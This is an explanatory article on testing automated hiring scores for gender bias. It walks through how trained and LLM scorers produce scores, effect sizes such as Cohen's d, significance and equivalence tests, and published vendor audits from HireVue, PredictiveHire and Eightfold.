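# Testing automated hiring scores for gender bias: group averages, effect sizes and what such audits can show

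## How a model scores applicants' text and what a gender audit compares

Automated hiring scores are numbers that software gives to job applicants based on text, which may be written answers, an interview transcript or a résumé. Employers use them to sort large pools of applicants, usually before a recruiter has spoken to anyone. One vendor, HireVue, reports in its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) that it has over 1,100 customers and has hosted more than 40 million video interviews, though that figure doesn't show how many were scored by software.

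A low score can end an application, so vendors, outside auditors and academic researchers check the scores for gender bias. One common check compares the average scores of women and men. If the averages are close, the usual conclusion is that the model shows no gender bias. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how the model produces the scores and on what the two averages leave out.

### From an answer to a number

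An applicant for a sales job might type 200 words in reply to an interview question about a time when they missed a deadline. A trained scorer, which is a model fitted before this person applied to examples that people had rated, turns those words into a number.

The developer first collects answers from earlier applicants and has people rate them. HireVue trained around 60 raters, and two or three of them scored each answer on a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert", using a guide describing the behaviour expected at each level. When raters disagreed widely, the company rescored the answer or dropped it. The model learns to reproduce these human ratings, so bias in the ratings can carry over into its scores.

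Next the text has to become numbers, which developers call features. The oldest method counts words. A refinement with the unlovely name TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives more weight to words that few other answers contain. In the version that Jayaratne and Jayatilleke (2020), in *Predicting Job-Hopping Motive of Candidates Using Answers to Open-ended Interview Questions*, used at the hiring vendor PredictiveHire, the feature for one word is

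(n / N) × (log(R / (m + 1)) + 1)

where n is how often the word occurs in the answer, N the number of words in the answer, R the number of answers in the whole collection and m the number of those that contain the word. If "customer" occurs 3 times in our applicant's 200 words, and 999 of 10,000 answers contain it, the feature comes to 0.015 × (2.30 + 1), or about 0.05.

Word counts treat "client" and "customer" as unrelated, but embeddings capture their similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers for a word, learned from large collections of text so that words with similar uses have similar lists. A developer can represent a whole answer by averaging the lists of its words. If each list had only two numbers, "missed" at (0.2, 0.8) and "deadline" at (0.6, 0.4) would average to (0.4, 0.6). Real lists are much longer. The language model HireVue uses, which also takes account of the words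 around each word, represents an answer as 768 numbers.

The developer then fits a model that links features to ratings. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum,

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where the x's are the features and the b's are weights. The fitting procedure picks the weights that make the squared differences between scores and human ratings, added up over all the rated answers, as small as possible. Some vendors ask for more than accuracy. According to HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide*, the company's fitting procedure also penalises score gaps between demographic groups. A small gap in a later audit of such a model is partly a training target that the developer hit, which is worth knowing before treating it as independent evidence.

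The applicant's answer now goes through the same steps with the weights fixed, which produces a score. The score affects the applicant only when somebody acts on it. *Building trust and transparency*, from Sapia.ai (formerly PredictiveHire), describes one arrangement. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the top 40% of applicants get a "Yes" recommendation, the middle 20% a "Maybe" and the bottom 40% a "No". Employers may use the recommendations, the scores or both. HireVue likewise leaves thresholds to the employer, so a score high enough to advance an applicant at one company may be too low at another.

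### The job-hopping model

The PredictiveHire model is a good example because Jayaratne and Jayatilleke describe its data and methods in some detail. It was built to predict from interview answers how inclined an applicant is to keep changing jobs. The data came from 45,899 people who had applied for jobs in healthcare, retail, sales, call centres, airline cabins and elsewhere. Each had answered five to seven open questions in an online chat, writing 235 words on average.

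The applicants rated themselves, rather than having a panel of raters judge their answers. They used a published questionnaire of eight statements about moving between jobs, such as that boredom is a good reason to move. Each person responded to at least six of the statements on a five-point scale, and the number to predict was the average of their responses, from 1 to 5. A higher number means a stronger inclination to leave, so applicants presumably want a low score here.

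The researchers compared five ways of turning the answers into features:

- TF-IDF weights for the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases
- the strength of each of 100 topics, which an algorithm derived from words that tend to occur together
- averaged word embeddings
- a single embedding for the whole answer
- the share of words falling into each of 76 ready-made psychological and grammatical categories

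For each, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 20%. The best result came from averaged word embeddings on answers of at least 150 words, with a correlation of 0.35 between predicted and self-rated scores. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, and 0 would mean none. Squaring 0.35 gives 0.12, so the predictions account for about 12% of the variation in applicants' self-ratings.

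The job-hopping model is a weak scorer by the standard of HireVue, which reports an average correlation of 0.69 with its expert raters over 99,411 rated responses. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because HireVue's raters judged the same answers that its model processes, while the job-hopping model had to infer a self-description from answers to quite different questions. More important for an employer, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke, both PredictiveHire employees, did not test whether the score predicts actual job-hopping, leaving that for later work. They found that longer answers tended to get lower scores (a correlation of −0.15), as did more formal ones (−0.22).

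The paper does compare the scores by gender, using the held-out data:

| Group | Mean score | Number of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.31 | 1,339 |
| Men | 2.33 | 1,348 |
| No gender given | 2.32 | 2,047 |

Women's mean score is 0.02 points lower than men's. The researchers report an effect size (the gap relative to the spread of scores) of 0.15 and call the result an important indication of the model "not showing bias towards any gender". The gender check consists only of this small table and a few lines of text.

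### A large language model as the scorer

A large language model (LLM), a general text model that follows instructions in plain words, can score applicants without rated examples. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested this on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. As far as they knew, the district used no algorithm. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the job requirements and each applicant's résumé and transcript of recorded interview answers. They told it to summarise the candidate's qualifications in prose, then rate experience, professionalism and fit from 1 to 5, and finally give an overall recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

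GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but the method is still in use. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) applied it to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored candidates on qualities such as fit with Japanese workplace culture.

This approach saves the cost of collecting human ratings, but the developer then cannot report how well the model's scores agree with human judgment. Gaebler and colleagues say it is hard to determine how far the scores reflect a candidate's qualifications. They relied on informal inspection, in which the top-rated candidates generally had more experience and more polished answers. The scale was also coarse. Because scores were whole numbers from 1 to 5, the researchers could set a cut-off only at 3, 4 or 5, and all candidates with the same score passed or failed together.

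### What an auditor needs

An auditor can compare average scores in the same way whatever kind of model produced them. The auditor needs the score and recorded gender of each applicant in a sample that resembles the people the employer will later score.

The mean and standard deviation summarise each group's scores. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of applicants. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how widely the scores spread. Scores of 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.63, while scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1.41. The gender table for the job-hopping model contains means and counts but no standard deviations.

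Gender is often the hardest of these to get. Once a model is in use, HireVue depends on its customers to supply it. Gaebler and colleagues had no self-reports and coded gender by watching the interview videos. Eightfold published an audit of its automated interviewer as *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026). The calculation included 1,250 men and 395 women who had stated their gender and left out another 1,235 people, 43% of the total, whose gender was unknown. The share without a stated gender in the job-hopping table is also 43%.

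Missing records can distort a comparison when the missing people differ from those who remain, as they may in the job-hopping data. The table's averages, 2.31 and 2.33, cover only applicants who wrote at least 150 words. If the held-out fifth was a random draw from all 45,899 applicants, that rule kept about 86% of the women, 73% of the men and 35% of those who gave no gender. Longer answers went with lower scores. If the same pattern holds among short answers, scoring everyone would have raised the men's average more than the women's and widened the gap. The paper has no figures to settle this.

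Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, list this kind of mismatch, between the data and the people a system serves, as selection or sampling bias. Ordinary use of a scoring system also creates it. At HireVue, applicants may opt out of automated scoring, and a human reviews answers with too little content, so the scores include neither those applicants nor those answers.

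### Unequal treatment and unequal results

"Gender bias" can mean two things here, which US law calls disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional harm to someone because of sex, race or another protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral policy does disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group, regardless of intent. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. The rule applies to everyone but excludes far more women than men. The employer may defend it by showing that workers need the height to reach the shelves, and applicants may respond that they could use a step stool.

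In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) found the doctrine of disparate impact unconstitutional as applied to employment, but the opinion leaves the statute and private lawsuits in place (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*). The distinction is useful whatever happens to the law.

An employer who deducted half a point from every woman's score would be treating women differently. A scorer that applies the same weights to everyone but rewards phrasing more common among men is closer to the height rule. Comparing averages is a check on results, so it can reveal a gap that needs explaining but cannot show whether gender changed any particular applicant's score. Gaebler and colleagues found that pass rates differed between groups at some of their cut-offs, but they could not tell from those figures alone whether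 the model was biased or the groups differed in qualifications.

The same difficulty arises when there is no gap. If the women in a pool are better qualified on average, and the model lowers their scores by just enough to cancel that advantage, the average scores for women and men will be equal.

### The inference from alike averages to a fair model

Spelled out, the reasoning behind a reassuring comparison of averages runs:

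1. The sample represents the applicants whom the model will score.
2. In that sample, the average scores of women and men are alike.
3. Alike averages mean alike selection.
4. Alike selection means alike treatment of equally able people.
5. Therefore the model is fair.

Few people write the argument out in full, but parts of it appear in vendors' documents. HireVue supports its claim that scored interviews lead to fairer treatment by arguing that small group differences in scores are likely to produce very similar passing rates. Sapia.ai's outside auditor tested selection directly as well as average scores, so it had less need of the third premise. The auditor found no evidence of practically significant disparate impact, and on that basis the company says its technology "can fairly power your talent strategy". Eightfold is more careful, stating that its audit does not certify the model as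 free of bias and that no audit can.

An auditor can examine the first three premises with the scores, a record of gender, knowledge of the applicant pool and the employer's cut-off. The fourth is harder to examine because it concerns equally able people, and none of this information measures ability. The conclusion is about fairness, which Booth and colleagues define as a judgement that rests on values and varies between societies. They distinguish it from bias, which is a matter of measurement and which they define as systematic error that affects groups differently. Someone who accepts all four premises therefore reaches the conclusion only by also holding that fairness in hiring requires treating equally able people alike.

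## The gap between group averages and its effect size

Two groups' average scores almost never match exactly, so an auditor who argues that a model is fair because the averages are similar has to decide how small a gap counts as similar.

Suppose a model scores 500 applicants from 1 to 5. The 200 women average 3.60 and the 300 men average 3.50, so the mean gap, women minus men, is 0.10 points. Whether that gap is large depends partly on how much applicants' scores vary. A tenth of a point moves an applicant past many others if nearly everyone scores between 3.4 and 3.7, but past very few if scores are spread across the whole range from 1 to 5.

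Cohen's d, a common effect size for comparing two averages, combines the gap and the spread in one number:

d = (women's mean − men's mean) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation,

s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

Here n₁ and s₁ are the number of women and the standard deviation of their scores, and n₂ and s₂ are the same for men. The formula averages the two squared standard deviations, giving the larger group more weight, and then takes the square root. If the standard deviation is 0.48 for women and 0.51 for men,

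s = √[(199 × 0.2304 + 299 × 0.2601) / 498] = 0.50

and d = 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. The women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation above the men's. The sign depends only on the order of subtraction. All effect sizes below are women minus men, so a positive figure means that women scored higher, although some of the original papers subtract the other way.

### What an effect size of 0.20 looks like

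When d is 0.20, the two groups' scores mostly overlap. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the proportion of their area that overlaps is 2Φ(−|d|/2), where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below z. For d = 0.20, the overlap is 92%.

We can also convert d into the chance that a randomly drawn woman scores higher than a randomly drawn man. The woman's score is higher by 0.10 points on average. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.50 × √2, or 0.71, which is larger than that of a single score because both scores vary. The average difference is therefore 0.14 standard deviations above zero, so the woman scores higher Φ(0.14) = 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. In general, the chance is Φ(d/√2).

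| d | Overlap of the two curves | Chance that a random woman outscores a random man | Share of women above the men's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 56% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 64% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 71% | 79% |

The accuracy of these conversions depends on how closely the scores follow a bell curve. They suit a trained scorer with finely graded scores better than an LLM that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 5, where many pairs would tie.

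### Why auditors divide by the spread

Hiring scores use very different scales. Sapia.ai's scores run from 0 to 1, HireVue's raters use five levels, and one essay-scoring program discussed below produces totals from 18 to 90. A gap of 0.10 points would be a tenth of the range on the first scale and almost nothing on the last. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation removes the units, so an auditor can at least compare the results.

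Standardising also helps when the units are unfamiliar. In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) measured how strongly language models associate words for men and women with occupations and character traits. Their raw score is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and few readers could say whether a gap of 0.4 is worrying. In two sets of words the raw gaps were almost identical, at 0.41 and 0.40, both favouring men, but gender accounted for 13% of the variation in scores in the first set and 6% in the second.

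The raw gap is still worth reporting because recruiters see scores in points and employers set their cut-offs in points. On a five-level scale, a gap of 0.10 is a tenth of a level, which a hiring manager can compare, for example, with how far two raters typically disagree about the same answer. A d of 0.20 alone doesn't allow that comparison, because it could come from a gap of 0.02 points or 2 points.

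Small samples need a correction. A sample sometimes understates the true spread of scores and sometimes overstates it, and dividing by too small a number inflates d by more than dividing by too large a one shrinks it. On average, then, d comes out slightly too far from zero. Hedges' g, named after the statistician Larry Hedges, corrects for this:

g = d × [1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)]

With ten women and ten men, a d of 0.20 becomes a g of 0.19. With the 500 applicants in the example, g is still 0.20 to two decimal places. The correction deals only with the average error, and an estimate from 20 people is still far too noisy to be much use in judging a model.

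Experiments that score the same application twice, changing only the signals of gender, often report d_z instead of d. d_z divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, so it isn't comparable with d.

### Where "small" comes from

Audits usually interpret d using benchmarks of 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. The psychologist Jacob Cohen set these out in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, first published in 1969. He meant them for researchers who had to guess the size of an effect to decide how many people to recruit, and who had nothing better to go on. He illustrated 0.2 with the difference in average height between 15- and 16-year-old girls, and 0.8 with the difference between 13- and 18-year-old girls. He suggested that a medium effect is visible to the naked eye, and warned that the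 labels are relative to the field of study.

Cohen's benchmarks classify effects by how easy they are to detect, not by how much harm they do, and a gap that is hard to detect can still be wrong. Suppose an employer deducts 0.10 points from every woman's score. If women and men would otherwise have scored alike, with a standard deviation of 0.50, d is −0.20. That is a small effect by Cohen's benchmarks, but the employer has deliberately treated every woman who applied unequally. The value of d would be the same if the gap came from a real difference in the quality of the answers.

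A slight bias in a model can affect more people than the same bias in one interviewer, because the model scores applicants for every employer that uses it. Even a slight shift in averages can change who clears a cut-off, especially a high one.

The labels aren't even consistent with one another. Shrestha and colleagues use R², the share of variation in scores that gender accounts for, and they also take their bands from Cohen. For two groups of equal size,

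R² = d² / (d² + 4)

so a d of 0.20 corresponds to an R² of 0.0099. Shrestha and colleagues treat anything below 0.01 as "unbiased", even when the gap is statistically significant. The gap in the worked example would therefore just qualify as unbiased under their rule, while the d benchmarks make it small. A d of 0.5, which is medium on one scale, gives an R² of 0.06, which is small on the other.

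The benchmarks help readers interpret an unfamiliar scale, and it makes sense to be more alarmed by a d of 0.8 than by one of 0.02. But a vendor that reports a "small" effect has only described the size of the gap relative to the spread of scores, and still has to argue that the gap is acceptable.

### Published effect sizes for trained scorers

Several studies have published gender effect sizes for programs trained to score essays and interviews. *Initial Investigation Into Computer Scoring of Candidate Essays for Personnel Selection* (Campion, Campion and colleagues, 2016) examined a program that learned to reproduce human ratings of applicants to a large US federal employer. The data covered 41,429 candidates over six years. Each candidate wrote six accounts of past accomplishments, of about 200 words each, to demonstrate six skills such as leadership, and was scored by three trained raters.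 Like the raters, the program also used test results, education and work history. Three of the researchers worked at universities and the fourth at a company, Campion Services.

In *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (2023), Rottman, Gardner and colleagues trained models to predict job performance from transcripts of recorded interviews. The interviews came from 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one organisation, and the measure of performance was the organisation's later ratings of the quality of 13,518 of them as teachers. The researchers compared nine versions of the model, combining three kinds of regression with three sets of text features, and tested them on the 30% of applicants kept out of training. All five authors worked at HireVue.

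*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, examines HireVue's competency scores. Four of the five authors were HireVue employees, and the fifth worked at Utah State University. The study covers 15 models, each scoring interview transcripts for one quality, such as dependability or problem solving. It reports gender gaps for a large mixed pool of applicants and for four individual employers. HireVue had no self-reported gender for the large pool, so software inferred it from still images of the applicants, with a reported accuracy of 99%.

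The table also includes PredictiveHire's job-hopping model, on which a lower score is presumably better. Jayaratne and Jayatilleke give its effect size without a sign; it is negative here because women had the lower average.

| Study and scores | Applicants | d, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| Campion and colleagues: written accomplishments and application data | 41,429 | 0.08 |
| Rottman and colleagues: nine models of teaching interviews | about 9,900 in the test data | −0.001 to 0.10 |
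| Liff and colleagues: 15 competencies, mixed pool | about 3,300 to 82,400 per competency | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Liff and colleagues: first employer | 633 women, 796 men | −0.14 |
| Liff and colleagues: second employer | 2,777 women, 596 men | −0.11 |
| Liff and colleagues: third employer | 1,080 women, 2,960 men | 0.06 |
| Liff and colleagues: fourth employer | 10,672 women, 1,446 men | −0.09 |
| Jayaratne and Jayatilleke: inclination to change jobs | 1,339 women, 1,348 men | −0.15 |

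Every figure is below Cohen's threshold for a small effect. At the largest, 0.15, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group about 54% of the time. If the figure from Campion and colleagues refers to the total score, as the average they quote beside it suggests, women scored about half a point higher than men on the scale from 18 to 90.

The gaps also run in both directions, so these studies do not suggest that trained scorers generally favour men, or women.

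HireVue penalized group gaps during training, which makes the near-zero results in the mixed pool less surprising. That penalty can't fully explain small gender gaps, though, because Rottman and colleagues' nine models had no such penalty. A model with a small gender gap can also have much larger gaps between other groups. In their best-performing version, women scored 0.065 standard deviations above men, while Black applicants scored 0.62 below white applicants and people aged 40 or over scored 0.52 below younger ones.

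The results for individual employers are less favorable to HireVue than those for the mixed pool. At three of the four employers, women scored about a tenth of a standard deviation below men, and the 95% confidence interval, a range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, lies entirely below zero in each case. Liff and colleagues write that 12 of their 14 intervals for gender and ethnicity at these employers include zero, but their table shows only nine that do. They conclude from the similar group averages that the models are "consistent and fair" to people of different backgrounds, but effect sizes alone can't support that conclusion.

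Most of this evidence comes from employees of the companies that sell the scores. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and outsiders could recalculate the gaps because anonymised data for both HireVue papers is available on request. But vendors choose which models to write up, and the interview transcripts remain private, which makes it hard for outsiders to examine what causes a gap.

### What d leaves out

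Cohen's d compares only the centres of two groups. Suppose women and men both average 3.50, but the standard deviation is 0.40 for women and 0.60 for men. Then d is zero, although men are more likely to have very high or very low scores. Pooling hides this difference in spread, and when one group is much larger, its spread largely determines the pooled figure. At the fourth employer in the table, women supply 88% of the weight in the pooled variance, so d is close to the mean gap divided by the standard deviation of women's scores.

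The size of d also depends on who applied. If an employer screens out the weakest and strongest applicants before anyone is scored, the standard deviation might narrow from 0.50 to 0.25. With the same model and the original gap of 0.10 points between women's and men's averages, d would double from 0.20 to 0.40. A more varied pool with the same gap would have a lower d. This is one reason a d from a vendor's mixed pool may not carry over to a particular employer. The four employers in HireVue's study also used different combinations of competencies, so differences in their applicants may not explain all of the variation between them.

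Random error also shrinks d, because it widens the spread of scores. When applicants took a HireVue interview for the same competency twice, on average about six weeks apart, their two scores correlated at 0.72. Some of that inconsistency reflects real changes in how people answered, but if all of it were random error unrelated to gender, it would reduce a true d of 0.20 to an observed 0.17. A less consistent scoring system would produce an even smaller d without being any fairer.

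The same gap gives a larger d when a model bunches its scores together. Trained models tend to do this because a model that can only partly predict the ratings it learned from produces scores near the average. As a result, d can be larger in the model's scores than in those ratings. The job-hopping model, for example, had a gap of 0.02 points and an effect size of 0.15. If the reported effect size is a Cohen's d, the predicted scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.13. The applicants' ratings of themselves had a standard deviation of 0.58, and with that spread the same gap would give a d of about 0.03.

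## Statistical significance, sample size and evidence of no difference

An effect size describes one sample of applicants. Next month's applicants would produce a slightly different effect size even if the model and the job market stayed the same, so an auditor needs to know how large a gap could arise by chance. Auditors usually use a significance test, which calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no true gap.

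"Chance" here refers to who happens to apply. A trained scorer with fixed weights gives the same answer the same score every time. An auditor who has every past applicant's score therefore knows the gap among those people exactly, and needs a significance test only to draw conclusions about other applicants.

### Welch's t-test

In the example from the previous section, 200 women averaged 3.60 with a standard deviation of 0.48, and 300 men averaged 3.50 with a standard deviation of 0.51. To test the gap of 0.10 points with Welch's t-test, the auditor first works out its standard error, which estimates how much the gap would vary from one sample to another:

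SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) = √(0.2304/200 + 0.2601/300) = 0.0449

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives t:

t = 0.10 / 0.0449 = 2.23

The auditor then compares t with the values that chance would produce if there were no true gap. These follow a curve much like a bell curve, but with fatter tails in small samples, where the standard deviations are themselves rough estimates. A number called the degrees of freedom determines how fat the tails are:

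df = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)] = 444

With 444 degrees of freedom, 2.7% of the area under the curve lies more than 2.23 from zero in either direction, so the p-value is 0.027. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this gap is significant. The 95% confidence interval is 0.10 ± 1.97 × 0.0449, or about 0.01 to 0.19 points.

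*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a p-value is calculated by assuming the true gap is zero, so it cannot be the probability that the gap is zero. A p-value of 0.027 therefore does not mean there is a 2.7% chance of no true gap. The calculation also makes other assumptions, for instance that nobody ran several analyses and reported the most convenient one. Welch's test treats applicants as independent, so if one person applied for six jobs and is counted as six applicants, p will usually be too small.

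An older version, Student's t-test, assumes that women's and men's scores are equally spread out. Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) recommend Welch's version as the default because it keeps the rate of false alarms closer to 5% when the spreads differ and loses little statistical power when they don't. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) show that the standard errors insurance auditors usually take from regressions are invalid because a pricing algorithm always quotes the same price for the same customer profile. In a plain comparison of two averages, their corrected formula gives almost the same standard error as Welch's.

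### Coarse or lopsided scores

When an LLM rates applicants in whole numbers from 1 to 5, the scores don't follow a bell curve. With several hundred applicants in each group, this usually does little harm, because averages of that many scores still vary in a roughly bell-shaped way. Small or lopsided samples are riskier. *Supplementary data for the paper "Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test"* describes simulations in which Welch's test behaved well with bell-shaped scores but produced too many false positives with skewed ones. Joost de Winter, who published them, suggests comparing whole distributions instead of only their averages.

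Two alternatives make no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Suppose three women score 3, 4 and 5, and three men score 2, 3 and 4. The Mann–Whitney test uses ranks, which amounts to comparing every woman with every man. The women score higher in six of the nine pairs and tie in two. Counting each tie as half a win gives the women 7 out of 9, or 78%. The test then gives the probability that chance alone would produce a share at least that far from 50%.

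A permutation test shuffles the gender labels to see how often a gap at least as large as the observed one appears. Among the six applicants, the women's average is one point above the men's. There are 20 ways to label three of the six as women, and 10 of them produce a gap of at least one point in either direction, so p = 10/20 = 0.5. With hundreds of applicants, there are too many possible labelings to check, so software tries several thousand random shuffles.

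The permutation test is the more natural choice here because it can use the gap between averages directly, while the Mann–Whitney test can find a difference between groups whose averages are identical. Neither test corrects for a bad sample, because tests of this kind still assume random sampling or random assignment, as Greenland and colleagues note.

### Missing real gaps and flagging trivial ones

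With 100 women and 100 men, the 95% confidence interval around d extends about 0.28 in each direction. A true gap of 0.2 will therefore usually go undetected. The test's power, meaning its probability of finding a gap of that size, is only about 29%. For two groups of equal size, the number of applicants needed in each for 80% power is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. For a d of 0.2, n is 393. Halving the gap to 0.1 quadruples it to about 1,570. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis, describes a "no-power zone" in which a group is too small for a test to reject the hypothesis of fairness.

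Very large samples cause the opposite problem. Suppose a vendor has scores for 300,000 women and 300,000 men, and d is 0.01. A random woman would outscore a random man 50.3% of the time, which hardly anyone would call a meaningful difference. But the standard error of d is only 0.0026, so p is about 0.0001.

Using a significance test as a pass mark favours vendors who test few applicants. It also encourages people to read "not significant" as "no difference", when a non-significant result is compatible with a range of true gaps, often including large ones. Researchers often make this mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim rested on a non-significant result.

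People shown confidence intervals are less likely to state flatly that an effect exists or doesn't, according to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. If an audit of 100 women and 100 men finds a d of exactly zero, an interval of −0.28 to 0.28 is much harder to mistake for proof of equality than the words "not significant".

### Testing for equivalence

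To support a claim that women's and men's average scores are similar, an auditor can use an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the gap is too large to accept and then checks whether the data rule that out. Drug regulators use this method to check that a generic medicine works like the original. Most fairness tests still start by assuming a gap of exactly zero, according to *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026).

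The auditor first declares a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. Suppose it is 0.05 points either way, and a sample of 2,000 women and 2,000 men then shows women 0.01 points ahead. With a standard deviation of 0.50 in both groups, the standard error is 0.0158. The auditor runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin:

t(lower) = (0.01 + 0.05) / 0.0158 = 3.79

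t(upper) = (0.01 − 0.05) / 0.0158 = −2.53

At the 5% level, the first test statistic has to be above 1.65 and the second below −1.65. Both meet these thresholds, so the auditor can reject gaps of 0.05 points or more in either direction.

The 90% confidence interval, from −0.016 to 0.036, leads to the same conclusion because it lies entirely inside the margin. The level is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at its own end of the interval.

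This test needs large samples. Lakens calculates that 80% power requires 1,713 people in each group if the margin is a d of ±0.1 and the true gap is zero. With 100 in each group, the 90% interval extends 0.23 either way, so an audit could not pass even at a margin of ±0.2, however close the two averages were. Eightfold's audit included 1,250 men and 395 women. With those numbers and no true gap, a comparison of averages would have about a 7% chance of passing at ±0.1 and about a 93% chance at ±0.2.

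The effect sizes and group sizes that vendors have published are enough to calculate approximate 90% intervals for some of the trained scorers in the previous section:

| Scores | d, women minus men | 90% interval | Inside ±0.1? | Inside ±0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue, first employer | −0.14 | −0.23 to −0.05 | No | No |
| HireVue, second employer | −0.11 | −0.18 to −0.04 | No | Yes |
| HireVue, third employer | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 | No | Yes |
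| HireVue, fourth employer | −0.09 | −0.14 to −0.04 | No | Yes |
| PredictiveHire, job-hopping | −0.15 | −0.21 to −0.09 | No | No |

Nobody set a margin for these models in advance, so the table is only an illustration. HireVue's mixed pool, where no gap exceeded 0.05, would do better. The job-hopping result is less reassuring than its developers suggested if their effect size is a Cohen's d. In that case, an ordinary significance test gives a p of about 0.0001, and an equivalence test cannot rule out a gap of 0.2.

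### Choosing the margin

The verdict can depend entirely on the margin, so it matters who picks it and when. Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025) chose theirs carefully in *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* Their study was a registered report, which means the journal accepted the plan before the researchers knew the results. They pooled data from 2,197 people who wore recorders that captured short snippets of their day, and estimated how many words each person spoke daily.

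An earlier study of 396 people found that women spoke 546 more words a day than men, a gap that was not significant, and concluded that the stereotype of talkative women was unfounded. For the larger study, Tidwell and colleagues set a margin of 1,000 words either way. They reasoned that the public discusses this gap in thousands of words, that a d of 0.1 was roughly 800 words, and that a wider margin would make it too easy to confirm the earlier result. They acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective.

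Women spoke an estimated 1,073 more words a day than men, with a 95% interval from 316 to 1,824. The interval excludes zero, so the data suggest some gap. But it lies partly inside the margin and partly outside, so the result was inconclusive under the rule set in advance. The researchers used a Bayesian interval rather than a pair of one-sided tests, but they compared it with the margin in much the same way. The whole interval lay beyond the margin only among people aged 25 to 64, where it ran from 1,492 to 5,074 words.

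Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for choosing a margin set it at the smallest effect their sample can reliably test. That would be a bad rule for audits, because the less data a vendor collected, the larger the gap it could call negligible. With 100 women and 100 men, the margin would be about ±0.41. Lakens also cautions that such a margin doesn't show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone.

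Huang and Hooker take the margin from regulators instead, and make the firm prove that it complies. One of their examples is a 5% price gap in Colorado's draft insurance rules. The firm passes their audit if the interval lies inside the margin and fails if it lies wholly outside. Any other result is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

That division seems right for hiring too. A wide margin benefits the vendor and harms applicants, so the vendor shouldn't set it alone. Whoever sets the margin should do so before seeing the scores, preferably in points, because d varies with the applicant pool. They should justify it by how a gap of that size would affect selection rates at the employer's cut-off.

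The burden of proof can reasonably change with the purpose of the audit. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) develop a stricter test for formal findings that a gap exceeds the margin, where a false accusation is a serious error, and a more sensitive test for early screening, where missing a problem is worse. A vendor that claims its averages are alike still needs an equivalence test, because compliance isn't established when a test fails to prove a violation.

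### When human scores differ and model scores don't

Significance tests can also mislead auditors when they compare a model's gender gap with the gap in human ratings. Liu, Dubosh and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Group-level Gender Bias in Professional Evaluations*, studied 3,162 assessments of medical students on hospital shifts, 1,395 of women and 1,767 of men. Each assessment had a short written comment and an overall score from 0 to 3. The researchers removed names and gendered pronouns from the comments, then trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to predict the score from the comment.

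Human raters scored women 0.08 points higher than men on average, a significant gap (p < 0.004). The gap in BERT's predictions was not significant (p = 0.152). This does not show that the model removed the gap, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that it did.

The results behind the two p-values differ less than the p-values suggest. Gelman (2019), in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, shows that if two identical experiments give p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, their estimates differ by only 1.1 standard errors, which could easily happen by chance. To find out whether the model changed the gap, auditors have to test the change itself.

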